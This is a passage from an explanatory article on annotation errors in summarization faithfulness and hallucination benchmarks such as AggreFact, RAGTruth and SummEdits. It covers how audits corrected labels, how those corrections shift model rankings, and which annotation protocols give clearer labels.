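| AggreFact, newer systems | 101 | 80 | At least 6% |
| XSumFaith | 63 of 160 | 27 | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | 55 of 160 | 34 | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | 28 of 160 | 13 | 8.1% |
| PAWS | 36 of 160 | 10 | 6.2% |
| Fourteen benchmarks | 344 of 1,749 | 117 | 6.7% |

Laban and colleagues report at least 6% in their analysis but more than 7% in their introduction. Nahum and colleagues estimate from their sample that at least 11.6% of the labels in the full XSumFaith dataset are wrong.

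Some of the labelling errors are plain slips. In BEGIN, the reply "She is the nominee in 2016", about Hillary Clinton, was labelled inconsistent, although the source calls her the Democratic nominee for that year. A PAWS paraphrase that turns a man's twin, Charles, into his "twin father" was labelled consistent.

Seo and colleagues warn against reading their figures as error rates for the original benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced the data first. When they applied the filter to 100 random items from each dataset, it kept 75 from AggreFact-CNN but only 15 from RAGTruth, a dataset of texts that language models wrote from supplied sources.

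A model's confidence helps show which labels to recheck. Of the labels that the ensemble of GPT-4 and PaLM2 disputed, 46% were wrong, rising to more than two thirds when the ensemble's confidence was above 95%. A team with little time could therefore start with the most confident disagreements, though the experts found some errors at every confidence level.

A second round of annotation isn't necessarily better than the first. Nahum and colleagues also had crowd workers with no special training relabel 400 of the items, with three workers per item. The researchers rejected almost half of the submitted work for reasons such as copied or meaningless explanations. Even in the accepted work, agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.07. Of the items that all three workers called consistent, 38% were labelled inconsistent both originally and after correction.

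### Items without a clear label

Seo and colleagues put the 159 ambiguous items, 9.1% of the total, in a separate set called GRAYFACTS. The other 1,590 items, with the 117 wrong labels corrected, form CLEARFACTS. They sorted the ambiguous items into four main kinds, which the bridge article can illustrate:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of GRAYFACTS | Example for the bridge article |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the source is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | Mayor Ana Ruiz leads Eastmere council. |
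| Linguistic: the wording is vague or has several meanings | 29.6% | The Old Bridge is a busy crossing. |
| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact that the source lacks | 20.1% | The Old Bridge is older than the Second World War. |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The Old Bridge carries almost 10,000 vehicles a day. |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these. Some items fit several, such as a football summary that says "Red Devils" where the article has "United". A reader has to both know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United and work out which United the article means.

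More than half of the ambiguity comes from missing context or missing knowledge, so a stricter protocol could have settled much of it. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a statement gives a person's full name when the document doesn't. The statement becomes ambiguous when a merged benchmark has no stated rule for true information that isn't in the document. VeriGray's Out-Dependent label would cover many of these cases.

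Models scored very badly against the original labels of GRAYFACTS. OpenAI's o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4, below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B at 13.5 and the specialised checker MiniCheck at 30.9. Seo and colleagues suspect that benchmarks label ambiguous cases differently, which may be true, but the way items were selected could produce these scores by itself. An item could enter GRAYFACTS only if at least one of the four models had disagreed with its label, so any model that resembles those four will disagree with most of the labels too. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles ambiguity.

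A comparison between models is more informative because it doesn't use the labels. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85.3% of CLEARFACTS but only 69.2% of GRAYFACTS, though choosing disputed items probably lowers the GRAYFACTS figure somewhat as well. Adding nine worked examples to o1's instructions reduced the share of GRAYFACTS items it accepted as supported from about 86% to about 60%.

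### Which way the corrections went

Laban and colleagues reviewed only summaries labelled consistent, so they could find missed errors but not false alarms. The other two audits could find both. In the four *TRUE* datasets, about 58% of the corrected labels changed to consistent, so false alarms were slightly more common than missed errors.

In the XSumFaith sample, 17 of the 160 summaries were labelled consistent, and 27 labels were wrong. At least 10 of the wrong labels were therefore on consistent summaries that annotators had labelled inconsistent. The other wrong labels could include errors in either direction.

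The changes to the AggreFact items in Seo and colleagues' audit went in different directions:

| Items | Supported, before → after | Unsupported, before → after | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 47 → 62 | 47 → 21 | 12 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 50 → 42 | 50 → 49 | 9 |
| All 14 benchmarks | 872 → 897 | 869 → 693 | 159 |

The published counts are slightly inconsistent. For AggreFact-CNN, at least 14 of the 47 "unsupported" labels must have been wrong. Across all the benchmarks, at least 67 of the 117 corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported.

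Laban and colleagues found that AggreFact's annotators had missed errors, while Seo and colleagues found that annotators of its CNN/DM summaries had often marked errors that weren't there. Both can be right. Suppose a benchmark has 900 summaries labelled supported, of which 5% are wrong, and 100 labelled unsupported, of which 30% are wrong. It contains 45 missed errors and 30 false alarms. An audit of only the "supported" group could find all 45 missed errors but no false alarms. An audit of 50 summaries from each group would find about 15 false alarms and only two or three missed errors. Neither would show which kind of error is more common in the whole benchmark.

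In such a benchmark, the false alarms would still lower balanced accuracy more than the missed errors. The 30% is a rough figure from the 47 filtered items, but errors on that scale could partly explain why no model reached 80% on AggreFact.

#### RAGTruth

Re-annotation of RAGTruth mostly found errors that the original annotation had missed. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assess 2,675 texts from the dataset. Its results differed from the original annotation on 1,546 texts, and two of the authors reviewed all of these. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the old ones.

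An earlier project, RAGTruth++, re-annotated 408 of the texts and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Oversights alone probably don't explain a tenfold increase. The new annotators may have applied a stricter definition or divided the same passage into more spans. Yu and colleagues themselves count additions as errors even when they are true.

Seo and colleagues found no such shift in their 100 RAGTruth items. The original labels were 50 supported and 50 unsupported, and the new labels were 50 supported, 43 unsupported and 7 ambiguous. Their items were single statements that had passed a filter, whereas Yu and colleagues judged whole texts, in which annotators have more chances to miss an error.

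### Scores and ranks after correction

Correcting the labels raised the scores of language models considerably. Nahum and colleagues tested nine models on their 640 items with the original and the corrected labels. These are five of them, with the area under the ROC curve and the rank in brackets:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 (3rd) | 0.93 (1st) |
| DeBERTa, first trained on entailment data | 0.93 (1st) | 0.91 (2nd) |
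| PaLM2 | 0.81 (6th) | 0.91 (3rd) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 (7th) | 0.86 (6th) |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.80 (8th) |

The scores of all seven prompted language models rose by between 0.09 and 0.12. The paper's headline improvement of up to 15% is GPT-4's gain as a proportion of its original score. The gap between first and second place is too small to mean much on 640 items, but the gains themselves are unlikely to be due to chance.

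The two DeBERTa models were the only ones that lost points. Nahum and colleagues had fine-tuned both on other items from the same four datasets, with the original labels. Of the test items whose original labels were wrong, 58% should have been labelled consistent, but plain DeBERTa labelled only 36% consistent. It had apparently learned the annotators' tendency to reject supported texts, and scored well on the original labels partly because it made the same mistakes.

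When the ensemble confidently disagreed with a training label, Nahum and colleagues either removed the item or flipped the label. Both methods improved the fine-tuned models, by up to 4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen items brought no such gain. Flipping worked better than removal when the ensemble was very confident, probably because it kept more training data. The size of the gain is a little uncertain because the same ensemble had chosen which test labels to review, so models trained to agree with it may have an advantage on the test.

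The ranking in Seo and colleagues' audit changed less. They compared nine models before and after correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items. These are the five highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked, with macro-F1 scores:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
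| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) |

MiniCheck gained the least of the nine models and o1 gained the most. MiniCheck led o1 by 0.7 points on the original labels, so a developer who relied on them might have chosen MiniCheck, though the lead was too small to justify much confidence.

MiniCheck's fall also depends on the mix of benchmarks. On the CLEARFACTS items from LLM-AggreFact, it still beats o1 by 86.7 to 85.4, though its lead on those datasets was larger with the original labels (81.6 to 77.3). o1 comes out ahead overall because it does much better on HoVer (84.6 to 76.8) and CoverBench (81.9 to 60.0), which require more complex reasoning. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for checking ordinary summaries against news articles. These models are now out of date, but the same problem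 applies to newer ones. *FaithLens* (2025), which tests a more recent detector on LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, acknowledges that ambiguity and annotation errors can significantly affect such evaluations.

### Why corrections favour the models that chose them

When labels are binary, reviewing an item where a model disagrees with the label can only change the label to match the model's output or leave it unchanged. The corrections can therefore raise the score of the model used to select the items but never lower it, even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

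Suppose 100 of the labels in a benchmark of 1,000 items are wrong. Metrics P and Q are equally good. Each is right about 765 of the 900 correctly labelled items and 60 of the 100 wrongly labelled ones, and their mistakes are independent. Reviewers check every item on which P disagrees with the label:

| Accuracy | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| With the original labels | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| With the corrected labels | 86.5% | 81.7% |
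| With perfect labels | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The reviewers correct the 60 wrong labels that P disputed. P now matches those labels and also the 40 wrong labels it had agreed with, which nobody reviewed. It therefore scores 100 out of 100 despite being wrong about 40 items. Q is right about only 36 of the 60 corrected items, and it loses marks whenever it is right about an item that still has the wrong label. The audit corrects most of the wrong labels, but it also gives P a lead of almost five points over Q, although the two metrics are equally good.

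The effect is smaller when models often make the same mistakes, because Q then gains from many of the same corrections. It could still explain part of the rise of GPT-4 and PaLM2 in Nahum and colleagues' ranking, since their outputs determined which items were reviewed. However, language models outside the ensemble gained nearly as much, and one of them, Llama 3 8B, gained more than PaLM2. This suggests that the corrections mostly fixed real errors.

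Seo and colleagues guarded against this bias by using four models from three companies to choose the items and leaving all four out of the ranking. But some of the ranked models are closely related to those four. o1 comes from the same company as GPT-4o and o3-mini, and several others are versions of Llama. The bias is probably modest here. If related models had a large advantage, the two Claude models should have gained much less than the rest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did gain less than o1 (10.0 points against 12.7), but Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 11.8, more than Llama 3.3 70B.

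### Errors that nobody reviewed

If a model agrees with a wrong label, no reviewer sees the item, so the counts from all three audits are minimums. Nahum and colleagues' ensemble disputed 182 of the 640 labels, of which 84 were wrong and 98 were right, so it was mistaken about roughly 18% of the correctly labelled items. If it was mistaken equally often about the wrongly labelled ones, a rough estimate of the total is 103 wrong labels, or 16% of the items instead of the 13% found. The true number could well be higher, because a subtle error that escapes annotators is also more likely to escape a model.

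A model may also repeat a wrong label because it memorised the dataset's labels during training, as Nahum and colleagues note.

Reviewing a random sample of the undisputed items gives some idea of how many errors the audit missed. Yu and colleagues did this for 70 of their 1,129 undisputed RAGTruth texts and found more than 98% of the labels correct, which means at most one error. However, the sample is too small to rule out a much higher error rate. With one error in 70, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to 7.7%, which would mean 87 wrong labels among the undisputed texts. Seo and colleagues say that preliminary experiments found few errors in the items they didn't review, but give no figures.

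The two re-annotations of RAGTruth also suggest that a disagreement-based review can miss errors. Yu and colleagues' detector found 83% of the hallucinated summaries and 89% of the hallucinated answers in their version, but only 72% of the hallucinated texts in RAGTruth++, which covers the same two tasks. Either RAGTruth++ contains errors that their auditing model did not flag, or its annotators counted more things as hallucinations.

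#### The influence of a model's explanation

Reviewers can also accept a model's objection too readily. Laban and colleagues' annotator judged GPT-4's explanations directly, and Seo and colleagues' reviewers read the model's reasoning before deciding. A plausible explanation can persuade someone that a small difference in wording is an error. This happened to the crowd workers in *STORYSUMM*, who accepted some of GPT-4's false objections.

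Nahum and colleagues avoided this by hiding both the label and the model's verdict. Their experts sided with the models in 46% of disputes, whereas Laban and colleagues' annotator found a real error in 79% of cases. The gap is at most weak evidence that explanations sway reviewers, because the two audits used different data and different kinds of disagreement. Explanations can also help by drawing attention to an error that a reviewer working alone would miss. Seo and colleagues let reviewers call an item debatable when they weren't sure whether to accept an explanation. Like Laban and colleagues' audit, Zhang and colleagues' recheck of summaries that five models had rejected could find only missed errors.

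#### False sources

All three audits check texts only against their sources. If a model disputed the "supported" label on the 1931 sentence, a careful reviewer would rightly count the objection as a model error. The error rates above therefore exclude labels that are factually wrong because the source is wrong.

Measuring those errors requires evidence from outside the source. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators gathered some by searching the web, and they labelled every answer, so they could also catch errors that model predictions don't contradict. But they searched only when the dataset's reference didn't settle the matter, so a false reference could still have led to a wrong label.

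## Protocols that produce clearer labels

The simplest improvement is to ask annotators whether each supported claim is also true. Most protocols omit this question, and no audit can recover the answers afterwards.

### Two questions for every claim

An annotator takes each claim in a summary and answers two questions about it:

1. Does the source support the claim? The annotator may use only the source.
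2. Is the claim true? The annotator must use evidence other than the source and write down what it was.

The second question applies to supported claims too. Without the rule about evidence, an annotator could cite the bridge article as proof that the bridge opened in 1931. The form also needs a date, because some claims stop being true, and a "could not verify" option, so that obscure facts don't count as false. Filled in during the week of the closure, it might look like this:

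| Claim | Supported? | True? | Evidence for the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere has closed its Old Bridge. | Yes | Yes | Council notice |
| The Old Bridge opened in 1931. | Yes | No | Town archive gives 1913 |
| The Old Bridge opened in 1913. | No | Yes | Town archive |
| The Old Bridge carries 9,000 vehicles a day. | Yes | No | Council notice: no traffic since Monday |
| The Old Bridge crosses the River Linn. | No | Yes | Map |
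| Mayor Ana Ruiz found the cracks. | No | No | Engineers' report |
| Engineer Tom Hale found the cracks. | No | Could not verify | Nothing found |

The "Supported?" column gives the faithfulness labels and the "True?" column the factuality labels. To label a whole summary, annotators apply the strict rule to each column separately. A summary made of the first two claims is faithful but not factual, and one made of the claims about the closure and the River Linn is factual but not faithful. Someone who wants a label like XSumFaith's "+Fact." can still compute it by accepting a "yes" in either column, and can count how many claims qualified only because they were supported.

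Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, used a procedure like this for answers to queries from a Chinese search engine. One annotator judged whether the supporting documents backed each sentence. A separate annotator, encouraged to search the web, then judged whether the sentence was correct and wrote a short rationale. They named all four combinations, including "faithful but incorrect", which they attributed to inaccurate or outdated sources.

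However, the second annotator could see the first one's label and was supposed to use it without relying on it alone. An annotator who sees "faithful" may well search less hard for errors, so hiding the label would be safer.

The main drawback is the time spent looking things up. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) reduced this time by having a version of GPT-4o with web search label every claim for both properties first. People then reviewed only the claims that the model had labelled false or unverifiable. The model was right on about 40% of those claims. On one subset, the review raised accuracy from 78% to 91%.

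Nobody reviewed the claims that the model had labelled true, because it was right about 90% of those. But if all these figures describe the same subset, about three quarters of the claims went unreviewed, and they contain more than four fifths of the remaining errors.

### Checking a sample of supported claims

In a large benchmark, most supported claims will be true and checking them all would be tedious. A random sample is enough to limit how many can be false. If a share $q$ of the supported claims is false, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains no false ones is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ that makes this probability 5%:

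$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no errors in 300 claims, the bound is about 1%. A single error in the sample means checking more claims to reach the same bound:

| Upper bound on false claims | Claims to check if none is false | Claims to check if one is false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

How tight the bound should be depends on which metrics the benchmark has to distinguish. In the earlier example with 1,000 sentences, a realistic fact-checking metric became better than a support-only metric once about 2% of the supported sentences were false. Finding no false sentences in a sample of 300 supported ones would rule out a rate that high, but finding none in a sample of 100 would not.

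The formula assumes that the sampled claims are independent and that the checkers catch every false one. Claims from the same article are not independent, since one careless reporter can get several facts wrong, so sampling one claim per article is better. If the checkers catch only 70% of false claims, the 1% bound becomes 1.4%.

A sample can also correct a metric's score. In the same example, annotators could check all 250 unsupported sentences and a random 150 of the 750 supported ones, with each sampled sentence counting five times. That takes 400 checks instead of 1,000. The estimate is noisy, typically falling anywhere from 25 to 75 false sentences when the true number is 50. It would still be enough to show that the XSumFaith shortcut is wrong to assume there are none.

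### SummEdits: labels from small edits

Two questions make it clear what a label means, but annotators still have to read a long source and notice small errors. Laban and colleagues made this easier in SummEdits, the benchmark they built for *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*. The protocol has three steps:

1. An annotator reads a document and a "seed" summary of it, and rejects the seed if it has any inconsistency or any flaw in its language or format.
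2. A language model makes many small edits to the seed, around 30 of them, some of which change its meaning.
3. The same annotator labels each edited summary consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The benchmark leaves out the borderline ones.

Suppose the seed is "Eastmere has closed its Old Bridge after engineers found cracks in two of its piers." Changing "closed" to "shut" keeps it consistent, and changing "two" to "three" makes it inconsistent. Changing "cracks" to "serious cracks" is borderline, because the article never calls them serious but the council did close the bridge. The annotator already knows the article and has approved the seed, so she only has to judge the changed words.

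Laban and colleagues applied the protocol to ten kinds of text. Agreement is Cohen's kappa, measured on the items that more than one annotator labelled (at least 20% in each domain):

| Domain | Items | Consistent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 819 | 39.2% | 0.91 |
| Podcasts | 500 | 32.6% | 0.91 |
| US bills | 853 | 42.3% | 0.90 |
| Chat messages | 664 | 36.4% | 0.90 |
| Shakespeare scenes | 814 | 46.4% | 0.96 |
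| Research abstracts | 466 | 31.1% | 0.93 |
| Meetings | 431 | 42.5% | 0.92 |
| Company earnings calls | 668 | 38.0% | 0.96 |
| Sales emails | 613 | 29.2% | 0.87 |
| Sales calls | 520 | 33.3% | 0.93 |

The whole benchmark took about 150 hours of annotation, or under a minute and a half per item, and cost about $3,000, or $300 per domain. FRANK estimated 30 minutes per item, and at that speed a new domain would cost about $6,000.

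The average of 0.92 slightly overstates agreement because it leaves out every item that any annotator called borderline. With those items included, the average is 0.82. Only about 6% of the edits were borderline, so excluding them removes few items, but it means the benchmark can't test how a metric handles doubtful cases.

A more serious weakness is that many labels depend on the same judgment about a seed. Most domains started from 40 documents, and 58% of all seeds passed the first step, which leaves roughly 23 seeds per domain. If an annotator misses an error in a seed, every "consistent" edit of that seed inherits it. Annotators found 17.8% of the ChatGPT-written seeds inconsistent and rejected them, so such errors were not rare before this screening. The 814 Shakespeare items also give a developer less information than 814 summaries of different scenes would.

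The errors are artificial too. GPT-3.5-turbo made all the edits, and 78% of the inconsistent summaries contain a changed name or phrase and only 22% an invented fact. Invented facts are much more common in real XSum summaries. Laban and colleagues warn that the choice of editing model may favour similar models, and that edited summaries can't show which summariser is most faithful.

Known edits make it possible to locate an error automatically. *PrefixNLI* (2025) compares each inconsistent SummEdits summary with its seed, strips the words they share at the beginning and end, and marks what is left as the error. This works well for a single change, but if a summary has one change near the start and another near the end, the marked span also includes the correct words between them.

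### BUMP: pairs that differ by one error

In *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers edited reference summaries from CNN/DM, introducing one error per edit with as small a change as possible. For 100 summaries, they had to produce seven specified types of error, which gave 693 pairs of original and edited summaries. For another 100, they could introduce any error, which gave 196 more pairs and a total of 889. Workers earned 50 cents per edit. Ma, Cao and colleagues checked every edit in the first group and corrected the error type in 16% of cases.

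Pairs allow a test that ordinary labels don't, namely how often a metric gives the damaged summary a lower score than the original. The results can differ greatly from the area under the ROC curve, which compares scores across all the articles. On the 693 pairs:

| Metric | Damaged version scores lower | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 0.60 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 0.72 |
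| Q² | 65.7% | 0.64 |

BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to a summary, given the article. It nearly always gives the damaged version of a summary a lower score than the original, but its scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries overlap so much that no single threshold separates them well. It would be useful for choosing between two versions of a summary but poor for deciding whether to publish one.

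Nobody verified the reference summaries that serve as the "faithful" half of each pair. Ma, Cao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the edited version is still less faithful than the reference. That is enough for the pairwise test, but not for the ROC curve. Tam and colleagues found that about 30% of the CNN/DM references they checked needed editing. If the same is true here, even a metric that classified every summary correctly would reach an area under the curve of only about 0.85.

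This may partly explain why metrics score lower on BUMP (mostly 0.5 to 0.7) than on a set of model-written CNN/DM summaries (mostly 0.70 to 0.84). But the errors also differ. A BART summariser assigns lower probability to the human-edited summaries than to its own, and the ranking of metrics changes between the two datasets. QuestEval, for example, came last on the model-written summaries but near the top on most of BUMP. A developer who wants to catch a particular model's errors therefore still needs labelled examples of that model's output.

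#### Editing the source instead

SummEdits and BUMP change the summary, so neither is designed to produce claims that are supported by the source but false. Changing the source does produce such claims. FaithConflict, the dataset from *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, has 940 pairs of documents written to the same template, one with a true claim and one with a false claim. Two of the paper's authors reviewed every generated pair and rewrote or discarded those with ambiguous truth values or differences in wording that might reveal the answer.

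A benchmark could include two versions of an article about a bridge that opened in 1913, one with the correct year and one with 1931. A faithfulness metric should accept the summary "The bridge opened in 1931" for the second version and reject it for the first. A factuality metric should reject it for both. A few hundred such pairs would show which property a metric measures, without a search for mistakes in real news.

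### Tests without new human labels

Some tests need no verdict on any summary, because they only look at how a metric's score moves when the text changes.

#### Edits that keep the meaning

If a rewrite says the same thing as the original, a metric should give both the same score. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o rewrite human summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers in seven ways. They then scored the originals and the rewrites with six metrics. The average scores moved most on the legal summaries:

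| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

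AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores fall by about a third or slightly less when a summary is paraphrased. MiniCheck scores barely change, except on the "negated" versions, which were supposed to express the same content using equivalent negatives.

That exception probably has more to do with the edits than with MiniCheck. An entailment model classified between 54% and 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in their own example, the edit changes a statement that neural solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they don't, and a metric should lower its score for that. No person checked the edits, so the large drops in the "negated" column are not good evidence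 of a weakness.

This kind of test also can't stand alone, since a metric that gave every summary the same score would pass it perfectly.

#### Errors added in steps

The opposite test makes a text steadily worse and checks that the score falls. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions with reference answers and had a language model paraphrase each answer. Their software picked out the important facts, sorted them into four groups and altered one more group at each step. In an answer about American independence, the first step changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5. By the last step, the answer has the colonies breaking away from Spain instead of Britain.

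The score should fall as the level of corruption rises from 0 to 4, so the ideal correlation is −1. RAGAS, which splits an answer into claims and compares them with the reference, reached −0.87. A cheaper version with an open model and an entailment classifier reached about −0.83. Six language models used as judges had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74.

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the judges detect errors less reliably, but the measure favours metrics that count errors. A perfect judge that applied the strict rule, giving 1 to the correct answer and 0 to all four corrupted ones, would have a correlation of only −0.71 with the corruption level, about the same as the better judges here. Part of the gap may therefore come from how judges use the scale. The experiments also date from 2025, use models that are now old, and compare answers with reference answers instead of summaries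 with sources.

Two evaluators compared the machine-made corruptions with ones written by an expert, without knowing which was which. They had no clear preference in 85% of the pairs, which suggests that the software does about as well as the expert. However, their individual choices agreed little better than chance (kappa = 0.113). Some corruptions missed the point of the answer or made it contradict itself, so anyone reusing the method should read a sample of the output first.

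### Judging one relation at a time

Synthetic errors can't replace labels on summaries that models write. LongEval and STORYSUMM suggest that judging these summaries in smaller units helps annotators notice errors, but it is hard to decide how small a unit should be. For example, "The man died of measles" looks like a single claim, but if the source says that he died and that the cause is unknown, only his death is supported.

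Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, split sentences further with a method called QASemConsistency. A parser turns each sentence into short questions and answers, and each pair expresses one relation between a verb or event noun and something connected to it. "Mayor Ana Ruiz found the cracks in the Old Bridge" would become:

| Question and answer | Supported by the article? |
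|---|---|
| Who found something? Mayor Ana Ruiz | No |
| What did someone find? The cracks | Yes |
| Where did someone find something? In the Old Bridge | Yes |

Workers annotate in two steps. They first mark any answer that the source neither mentions nor implies, such as the River Linn, and every pair with that answer automatically counts as unsupported. They then judge the remaining pairs. As a result, the labels also separate extrinsic errors from intrinsic ones.

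The rule for outside knowledge is unusually precise. Workers may combine the source with common knowledge, but the claim must not follow from common knowledge alone. If the source says that boiling water spilled on Max's hand, it supports the claim that water hotter than 80°C spilled on his hand, but not the claim that water boils at 100°C, which a reader would know anyway. Workers may look up the meaning of a term, but not search for confirmation of a claim. An annotator from Eastmere who applied this rule would reject the river sentence, because she knows it without the article. People can still disagree about what counts as common knowledge, and VeriGray's Out-Dependent label was meant to settle such cases.

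Three trained crowd workers judged each of 3,098 pairs. Fleiss's kappa was 0.72 for news summaries, 0.67 for answers from search engines and just under 0.8 for biographies. All three figures are higher than those for FRANK's sentences and CLIFF's marked spans, though many small relations are easy to judge.

There is better evidence that the method improves the labels themselves. The 74 news summaries came from CLIFF, whose annotators had found no error in 20 of them. Cattan and colleagues' workers found unsupported content in ten of those 20. On inspection, seven of the ten did contain an error, two were debatable and one was a false alarm. One of the seven said that talks with Russia were meant "to broker" an end to hostilities in Syria, where the article said "to sustain" one.

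Annotators don't judge adjectives separately, so "John's blue car" gets a single answer even if only the colour is wrong. The method also misses errors in how events are connected, and would treat "John missed the train and arrived late" the same as "John arrived late and missed the train". The parser is far from perfect, and annotators never see the relations it skips. Smaller units also create more chances for a false alarm. A sentence has 6.3 pairs on average, so if the final label for each supported pair is wrong 2% of the time, the strict rule rejects about 12% of fully supported sentences.

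### What a benchmark should publish

Even a good protocol is hard to use if its details are missing. Many of the doubts about XSumFaith, SummaC and AggreFact concern things that their makers knew and could have written down in a page or two:

| What to publish | What it lets a reader find out |
|---|---|
| The exact question and instructions | What a positive label means and what happens to doubtful items |
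| The evidence that annotators could use | Whether true additions count as errors, and whether the source could serve as proof of itself |
| Every item that was skipped or removed, with the reason | Which labels are assumptions, and which hard cases are missing |
| Each annotator's vote, with an anonymous identifier | How labels would change under another voting rule |
| The code that converts votes into labels | Whether two benchmarks treat the same annotations differently |

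A single line in the instructions can change many labels. Zhang and colleagues published the full prompt they gave their language-model judges, and its guidelines end with "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". SummEdits told annotators to label such cases borderline and then dropped them. A developer with only the final labels from each could not tell that the two protocols handle doubt differently.

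Publishing a reason for every negative label also helps, because a reader who doubts a label can check one specific objection instead of rereading the whole source. The annotations in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) include an explanation of what is inconsistent, instructions for fixing it and a corrected summary.

### What to check before trusting a score

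Someone choosing a metric can learn a good deal from a few checks, most of which take minutes:

- Find out whether the labels record faithfulness or factuality.
- Look at how the benchmark labels true additions, and run the metric on some.
- Count the items in the smaller class, since a few wrong labels there can move balanced accuracy a lot.
- See whether the reported score depends on a threshold tuned on the same benchmark.
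- Check whether the metric, or a close relative, helped to create or correct the labels, or trained on data from the same annotators.
- Read 20 or 30 of the items that the metric supposedly got wrong. If the metric turns out to be right about many of them, the score mostly reflects the labels.

A score on someone else's summaries is still only a rough guide. With the SummEdits protocol, a team can build a test from its own documents for a few hundred dollars and add some real errors from the summariser it plans to use.
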